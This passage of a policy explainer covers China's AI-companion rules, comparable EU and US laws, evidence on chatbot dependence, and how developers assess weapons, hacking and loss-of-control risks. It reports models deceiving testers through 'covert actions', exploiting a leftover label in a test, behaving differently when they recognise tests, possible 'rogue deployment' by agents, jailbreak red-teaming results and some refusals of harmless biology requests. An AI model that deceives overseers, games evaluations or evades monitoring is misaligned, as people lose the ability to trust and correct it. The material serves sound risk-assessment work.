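In *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen*, Thorbecke calls the final rules far more watered-down than the draft. Concordia AI's newsletter, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, more accurately describes them as softer on industry overall but stricter on children. Even for children, though, the final rules are looser in one respect. Under the draft, a 15-year-old needed a guardian's consent for any emotional companionship. The same teenager can now use a non-romantic companion without consent, but cannot have a virtual girlfriend even if the parents agree.

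There was a good argument for dropping the human takeover. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly appeared in a conversation the user thought was private.

Dropping the duty to assess dependence is harder to defend. The draft's safety assessment also had to cover how well the provider carried out that duty. Under the final text, a provider must warn users when it finds signs of dependence, so a provider that looks less carefully has to give fewer warnings. Providers must still be able to warn of excessive dependence, but the measures do not specify how reliable the warnings must be.

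### How the largest platforms reacted

Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's biggest AI apps, closed their custom characters by 15 July instead of adapting them. Zhang told 冯 that users had created too many characters for the platforms to check, and that a tool could turn into a companion without being noticed. According to Just Security, Doubao alone had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, far above the thresholds. A regulators' campaign in Shanghai removed 14,000 characters and other agents that broke the rules.

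Doubao announced the closure less than two weeks in advance. In CNA's *'Like my lover'*, a user about to lose her companion of two years describes it as like family. The measures require providers to give notice before closing a service, but they set no minimum period and do not require support for users who have become attached, although a sudden loss may harm a dependent user.

Smaller apps stayed open. A People's Daily report carried by 杭州网 found that several now verify adults' identities and some lock minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. But reporters from the Nandu news service found one app still offering sexualised characters after the rules took effect. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to its companion app Maoxiang, whose privacy policy says only that it "may" verify age. The measures could leave some users worse protected if they move from large platforms to ones with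 weaker safeguards.

### Notices, bans and safeguards in the EU and the United States

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. For an ordinary companion app, this duty only requires the provider to notify users.

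The law firm Han Kun (2026) argues that people are much less likely to become emotionally dependent when they know they are talking to a machine. That may be true of people who would otherwise be fooled, but many users of companion apps already know. CNA quotes a user who wrote of falling in love with "a string of code".

Article 5 of the AI Act goes further and bans some practices outright. A provider may not offer a system that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also may not exploit weaknesses due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A companion that threatens to "die" unless a lonely pensioner hands over their savings could well break these rules. But a companion can be habit-forming without meeting the tests for distorted decisions and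 significant harm, so Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* goes too far when it suggests that any companion designed to hook users would clearly break them.

The article does not require an assessment, although a careful company would do one to avoid breaking the ban. A formal assessment may become necessary for companies that infer emotions from a user's face or voice, because the AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027. The EU code's category of harmful manipulation applies only to providers of the most capable models, so it does not cover a start-up that builds a companion on someone else's model.

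California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a published protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit material. From 1 July 2027, they must also report every year on their efforts to prevent self-harm. The reports will cover crisis referrals and protocols but not users' dependence on the chatbot.

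New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users of all ages, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human.

| Rule | Assessment of risk | Safeguards | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Yes, sent to the provincial regulator | Yes, with extra protection for minors | AI disclosure and a reminder every two hours |
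| EU, Article 50 | No | No | AI disclosure unless obvious |
| EU, Article 5 | No | Ban on harmful manipulation | No |
| California SB 243 | No, only yearly reports on self-harm prevention | Crisis protocol, limits on sexual content for minors | AI disclosure if users could be misled; breaks for minors |
| New York | No | Crisis detection and referral | Repeated AI disclosure |

Chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington will take effect on 1 January 2027. Just Security reports that, for minors, they restrict manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user had abandoned it. No American law yet generally prohibits making adults dependent on chatbots.

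### How strong is the evidence on dependence?

Surveys show that many young people turn to AI for emotional support. In 2025 the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 school pupils in seven provinces. 杭州网 reported that over 60% had used AI and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them. Xinhua reported that more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people.

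The last figure comes from a survey at one point in time, so it cannot show whether AI made those children withdraw or whether children who were already withdrawn preferred AI. American data have the same limitation. Just Security cites a JAMA study from June 2026 in which nearly one in five adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those users had found the advice helpful. The second figure doesn't rule out dependence, because people can come to depend on something they find helpful.

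*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week controlled trial with 981 adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. The finding on dependence is hard to reconcile with rules that assume intimate conversation creates it.

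The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it could not compare use with no use. The trial lasted only four weeks, while some users keep up these relationships for years. The participants were adults, whereas the strictest rules protect children.

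However, Just Security notes findings that even brief exchanges with a chatbot can ease loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason for concern about heavy users than for a particular time limit, such as two or three hours.

Providers could produce much better evidence than outside researchers can. A company with 100,000 monthly users could randomly assign some new adult users a less flattering companion, then compare the groups' loneliness and contact with friends after six months. China's assessment would be a good place to report such a comparison, but the measures do not require one.

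### Catastrophic risk or consumer protection?

The argument for treating dependence like a catastrophic risk is based on its scale. If a chatbot with 300 million users seriously isolated only one in a thousand, it would harm 300,000 people. A single update can change how it behaves toward all its users at once, and the damage might not become apparent for years. A companion that people trust could also influence how they vote. China's 2025 governance framework covers addiction to human-like AI as well as weapons and loss of control, and the EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and to society as a whole.

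California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from users' dependence on AI because it requires a single incident. The exclusion has some merit, because regulators can watch dependence develop, change the rules and help many of the people affected, whereas they may be unable to correct their mistakes after a pathogen is released. If providers had to include every widespread harm in their catastrophic-risk assessments, they might also move staff from testing for weapons-related risks to studying how long people use chatbots.

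A chatbot also needs very little technical ability to make users dependent on it. Thorbecke recalls ELIZA, a rudimentary chatbot from the 1960s, whose creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed at how quickly users became convinced it was human. Tests of a frontier model's abilities would measure little of this risk, which depends heavily on the companion's character, memory and prices. The companion's provider chooses these, and the provider of the underlying model may not know any of them.

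Consumer protection is therefore better suited to addressing emotional dependence, while the deliberate manipulation of whole populations fits the EU's category of systemic risk. Singer and Sheehan similarly suggest that legal liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals, and prescriptive technical rules for larger threats. California relies partly on liability by letting users sue.

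Lawsuits work poorly for gradual harm, however. A family can sue over a suicide, but someone who has slowly lost touch with friends has no single event to sue over and may like the product. Just Security concludes that dependence should be a separate regulated risk that companies address when designing products. An assessment could support such a rule within consumer law. China's user thresholds suit this assessment better than a compute threshold would, because a small model with a million devoted users can do more gradual harm than a frontier model that people don't confide in.

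## How is a model's ability to help with malware and chemical or biological weapons assessed?

Providers test whether a model would make the hardest part of an attack easier for a particular kind of attacker, and whether safeguards would keep that attacker from getting the help. The evidence is much stronger for malware than for chemical or biological weapons, because testers can let a model break into a real program on an isolated computer but cannot let a volunteer build a weapon.

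In September 2026 OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the highest danger level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. It rated the model one level lower for biological and chemical weapons, largely because of the model's scores on written questions.

### Who would attack, and what would stop them?

The assessment starts with who might misuse the model. Several specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) worry that AI could make an attack easier for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A provider has to consider a lone amateur separately from a state laboratory, because the laboratory already has the staff and equipment that the amateur lacks.

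The provider then looks for the step where that person is most likely to fail. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and an amateur has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the last. The chance of completing all five is 0.9^4 × 0.05, or about 3.3%. A model that guaranteed success on the first four steps would raise this to only 5%, while one that doubled the chance of success on the last step would raise it to about 6.6%. Assessors therefore concentrate on bottlenecks instead of counting the dangerous facts a model can provide.

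OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on the model, suggests that a main bottleneck for amateurs in biology is learning laboratory work, including the practical know-how people usually pick up by doing it (tacit knowledge) and the ability to find out why an experiment failed. For cyberattacks, OpenAI considers whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. Its scenarios include malware that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

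Recent misuse does not seem limited to amateurs. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic described five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said it had blocked scientists. The company noted that the same information can help someone develop a vaccine. An assessment that considered only amateurs would miss such scientists, and a filter would have trouble telling them from legitimate researchers.

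### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a provider's safety framework, at which the provider must add particular safeguards or stop. It is separate from the legal thresholds for training compute.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a human.

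In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also set out these conditions before the release. A model at this level requires safeguards even for use inside the company, because it could do damage before its release.

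Other leading providers' models have also passed their lower thresholds for weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore now assesses whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reviewers wanted new tests for this, more studies with human participants and independent risk assessments. Help for experts is probably harder to measure than help for novices, since few experts are available and they can already do much of the work.

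### Question sets

The cheapest method is a written exam. One of the best-known, written by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model must pick out every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored 55.8%.

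The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading models across the industry had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting in biology and chemistry.

A model's score also depends on how refusals are counted. On another of OpenAI's tests, with 60 questions on tacit knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%. Counting its 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct raises the score to 54, or 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model that refuses may still be able to answer, and somebody may find a way to make it do so. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which would give about 38 out of 44, or 86%. The expert score on this test is 80%, so Astra is above it under either company's method but below it if refusals count as wrong.

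### Red-teaming by experts

Red-teaming costs more than an exam, but skilled people can find problems that nobody thought to put into a question.

Four private companies tried to find jailbreaks for Astra. OpenAI told them which layer of safeguards had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users don't get. The testers looked for ways to get forbidden help without making the model much less capable, since some jailbreaks degrade its answers too much to be useful. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and the company says it added protections against them.

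If outside testers find no jailbreak, that is weak evidence that none exists. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard that blocked about 93% of them would still fail against half of the attackers who made ten.

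### Automated cyber exercises

Tests of hacking ability can be much more realistic. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that cyber operations take place entirely online, and that AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding. In a typical exercise, a model is given a vulnerable program in a closed environment and has to break in and retrieve a hidden code. Software can then check automatically whether it succeeded.

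Irregular, a security laboratory, ran three sets of exercises on Astra. In the one based on real software and hardware, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as before. The lower cost would let an attacker with a fixed budget try more targets.

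Old flaws make poor test material because a model may have memorized them in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. But in one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different historical flaw it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a version using only flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on this version, and it discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

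In the most realistic exercise, which had no prepared answer, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and asked it to find its own way to break into both. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

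The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced more complex scenarios for its cyberattack exercises.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Unlike these methods, a controlled uplift trial measures how much a model helps a person, by having similar people attempt the same task with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology.

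Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

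Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Growing cells was the easiest of the three tasks to compare because many people succeeded at it. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance.

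The trial also recorded partial progress, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If ten in 100 novices would complete such a task with the internet alone, about 14 would with AI, although the true number could be anywhere from seven to 26.

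These results are far weaker than one would expect from the exam scores. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Written questions describe the problem clearly, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not know what has gone wrong or what to ask.

But the trial does not show that current models are safe, because it tested models from mid-2025 and a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks. A newer concern is AI agents that operate specialised biological software by themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says these agents could make some abilities accessible to more people. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a sudden jump in AI's biological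 abilities, like the one Anthropic's Mythos brought in hacking, could come within a year.

In other respects, the participants had an easier task than a real attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to work in secret or turn a virus into a weapon. A successful attacker would also have to obtain dangerous material and spread it, which AI cannot do alone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk of such weapons, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

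Providers have generally responded to this uncertainty with caution. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that several added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices. This caution is reasonable when one mistake could kill thousands of people, even though it means treating a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is.

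### GPT-6 Astra, from test to safeguard

OpenAI's report on Astra, published on 3 September 2026, shows how a provider turns such results into a decision. For the High threshold in biology, it used four question sets and compared the model with experts:

| Test | Score to beat, based on experts | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
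| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With the adjusted scores, Astra passed three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The company said further laboratory trials might change this conclusion. It is considering dropping two of the tests because recent models score so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

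OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction for the Critical threshold, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments. Astra passed none of the four. The passing scores are provisional, and those for the three new tests are based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Low scores are reassuring only if the tests measure the abilities an expert attacker would need.

The cyber rating required more judgement. OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra defeat a well-protected browser and operating system, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The threshold also requires success against "many" critical systems, which two successes do not clearly meet. OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra Critical. It had rated GPT-5.6 only High in July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and before releasing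 Astra it had announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The Critical rating committed the company to expensive restrictions, so it is more credible than a finding of low risk would have been.

The safeguards work in layers:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- Detectors watch the model's internal activity and can pause an answer that seems about to become harmful.
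- Another pair of AI systems checks conversations, one for dangerous subjects and the other for content to block.
- The company can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help.
- Vetted researchers and security specialists can apply for wider access.

The last layer makes a large difference. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. It completed 92% of such requests for vetted defenders.

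SecureBio independently tested Astra's biological safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so ordinary biologists were more likely to be refused. Astra still answered about one in six dangerous requests, although SecureBio has noted that such answers vary a lot in how risky they are.

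OpenAI argues that one answer slipping through such gaps is not enough, because it expects an amateur to need repeated, specific help over many steps, which gives the other safeguards time to detect the misuse. That argument is plausible for a pathogen but weaker for hacking, where a single working attack program may be all a criminal needs. An attacker can also spread harmless-looking questions across several accounts, which OpenAI includes in its own cyber scenarios.

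OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice and is subject to California's SB 53. The main parts of its report correspond to these duties:

| Part of the report | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scenarios | Analyse the risk for each compulsory category | Assess catastrophic risk |
| Question sets, cyber exercises and red-teaming | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Summarise the assessment and its results |
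| Tests by SecureBio and Irregular | Use independent evaluators unless an exception applies | Describe the role of outside evaluators |
| Verdicts of High and Critical | Compare the model with the framework's risk tiers | Apply the thresholds in the published framework |
| Refusals, detectors, vetting and bans | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Apply the safeguards promised in the framework |
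| Encryption and limits on internal use | Protect the model from theft | Secure unreleased models and manage internal risks |

OpenAI's public report leaves out part of the evidence on its safeguards because some details could help attackers. An internal advisory group used a fuller, confidential account to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders can therefore check the reported scores more easily than that decision.

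### Scores that are too low or too high

OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, because better instructions, more time or further training might let it do more. In the browser exercise, for example, the model succeeded after 29 hours, so the testers would have recorded a failure if they had stopped at 24.

Providers partly correct for this by giving the model good tools and by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. That version did not always do better than the ordinary model. On one of OpenAI's biological prediction tests, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40. Skilled outsiders can look for abilities that the provider's staff missed, and a safety margin can allow for some of the abilities that nobody finds. These measures do not establish the most a model could do, because a technique invented next year may work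 on a model released today.

Scores can also be too high, as with the remembered flaw in ExploitBench. In a biological test that OpenAI has now retired, early versions of a model used a label left in the testing software to work out how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI noticed this only by reading records of the model's work. A provider that publishes a score without examining how the model got it may overstate or understate the model's ability. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which matters even more when assessing loss of control.

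### Comparing developers

Each provider chooses its own tests, so readers cannot rank companies by comparing their reports. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It gives each model a risk index that combines its dangerous abilities with its safety performance, so a very capable model can have a low index if it reliably refuses harmful requests.

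In the monitor's results for the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices. The indices for China's DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Within a year, the highest recorded index had risen by 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry.

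The models' safeguards varied even more than their abilities. Given one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of the models refused to answer more than four-fifths of them, while 35% refused fewer than one-fifth. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, but in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true if the models' abilities grew faster than their safeguards. Concordia also launched a new version of the platform in July, so different tests may account for some of the rise.

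Other comparisons also find that nationality is a poor guide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and use of outside testers. It gave failing overall grades to xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

Chinese government-linked tests reveal less about individual companies. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu medium-risk and three low-risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy publishes most of its results without naming the models, so it is hard for customers or foreign regulators to act on them.

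All these comparisons can show that one model refuses more often than another, but like the exams they rely on, they cannot show how many more people could make a weapon with a model's help.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of Astra's safeguards work only because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model loses that protection once somebody downloads it. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a provider using all the available safeguards can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse. He expects the first major AI-enabled attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

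The British AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. Kimi scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi also completed a simulated network attack once, which shows that it can succeed but not how often.

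The American models in that comparison had their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi helped to develop attacks without refusing. A criminal might therefore get more practical help from Kimi, even though it is the weaker model.

The gap in ability may also be temporary. The International AI Safety Report's 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described GLM-5.2 as a few months behind in August 2026. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, an open-weight model could match Astra by September 2027. However, Kimi's results suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability.

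Developers can try to make the model itself safer before release by removing dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning, or by making the model resist retraining. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says critics object that these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against people who try to get around them, but that it is too early to dismiss the methods.

A second proposal is to decide separately how openly to release each model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness, in which a provider shares a model more widely as it shows that doing so is safe. Some developers, including Zhipu with GLM-5.3 in September 2026, have begun to release models in stages. A staged release gives defenders time to fix their software, but this protection ends once the model's parameters are public.

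Open release also has benefits that a test of dangerous abilities cannot measure. Researchers can study the models, and companies can use them without depending on a foreign provider. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* argues that Chinese officials evidently did not consider it unacceptably risky to release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 openly, and that wide use of Chinese models may improve the country's standing abroad.

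These benefits are a good reason to publish most models, but they do not justify using a closed model's safety case for an open one. Before releasing the parameters, a provider should assume that attackers will remove the refusals, and should measure what the model can do without them. If the model then crosses the threshold for helping novices with weapons, filters and account bans cannot bring the risk back down, so the provider would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the model closed.

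## How are loss of control and other long-term risks assessed?

To assess loss of control, a provider has to find out whether the model could escape human control, whether it would try, and whether anyone would notice in time. Testers can't work out an attacker's needs and limits in advance, because there is no attacker. Tests can partly answer each question, but in 2026 the best-known test of autonomy ran short of tasks hard enough for the newest models, and models showed more signs of recognising when they were being tested.

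Past events are less useful for assessing loss of control than for assessing weapons risks. Someone assessing chemical weapons can study Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, but nobody has yet lost control of an AI system with catastrophic results, so there is no record from which to estimate how likely that is or which warning signs would come first.

The harm may also start before release, while a company's own staff use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from those failures, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. An assessment due only at release would have come too late to catch these failures. California's summaries on internal use are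 meant to fill that gap, but a company normally sends them only every three months.

### Breaking the risk into parts

| Part | What testers can measure | Why the result is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How long a task the model can complete without help | Few test tasks are long enough for the newest models |
| Self-replication | Whether a model with tools can copy itself to another computer in a closed environment and keep the copy running | Real systems have different defences, and a model can try many times |
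| Deception | How often the model withholds or distorts information | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Speeding up AI research | How fast a company's models improve compared with the earlier trend | Hiring, data and new ideas also speed up research |

Autonomy has the clearest unit of measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR gives no precise figures above 16 hours because only five of its 228 tasks take a human that long or longer, so a single extra success moves the score on those tasks by 20 percentage points.

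To measure deception, testers need to define it as something they can count. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, counted "covert actions", meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task, and found them in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This definition leaves out some deception, because a model could mislead its users with statements that are all true and complete.

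The speed of AI research also belongs on the list, though its link to risk is less direct. If a model helps to build its successor, the successor arrives sooner, and people have less time to check it before it starts work on the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at choosing goals. If Claude began to catch up with humans at choosing goals, that would be an important warning. However, this skill is harder to test than carrying out experiments, because experts often disagree about which experiment is worth running.

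To judge how dangerous a model is, an assessor has to consider what it can do, whether it would misuse that ability and whether the company would catch it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tried to do this for agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by examining the agents' abilities, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals people intend) and the companies' monitoring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

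That conclusion is a judgement about plausibility, not a probability, and companies' own conclusions are similar. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The EU code allows ratings in words, but an outsider can hardly show that "low" is wrong when nobody has said what probability it stands for.

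### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this risk. The company reaches it when AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one year, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

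Anthropic's early evidence was weak. In February 2026 the company reported a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests. It objected that Anthropic's staff survey was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that a missing answer had been counted as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

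Measuring output also leaves it unclear how much AI speeds up coding. In July, METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced. The rise is consistent with AI making coding at least 23 times faster, if extra code was worth little and researchers spent the time they saved on other work. It is also consistent with AI making coding only moderately faster, if extra code was very valuable.

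Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

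METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

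The most detailed outside evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The group spent 11 weeks studying training data, internal surveys and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

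The public part of the case relies mainly on an index that combines many test scores. According to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

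METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the October speed-up and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, a figure it called a subjective estimate. Staff who voted in informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But the company's models were not improving 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

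METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later rise, and the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. But some growth rates had recently increased further, and the index has sometimes understated practical effects.

#### What the dispute means for a legal duty

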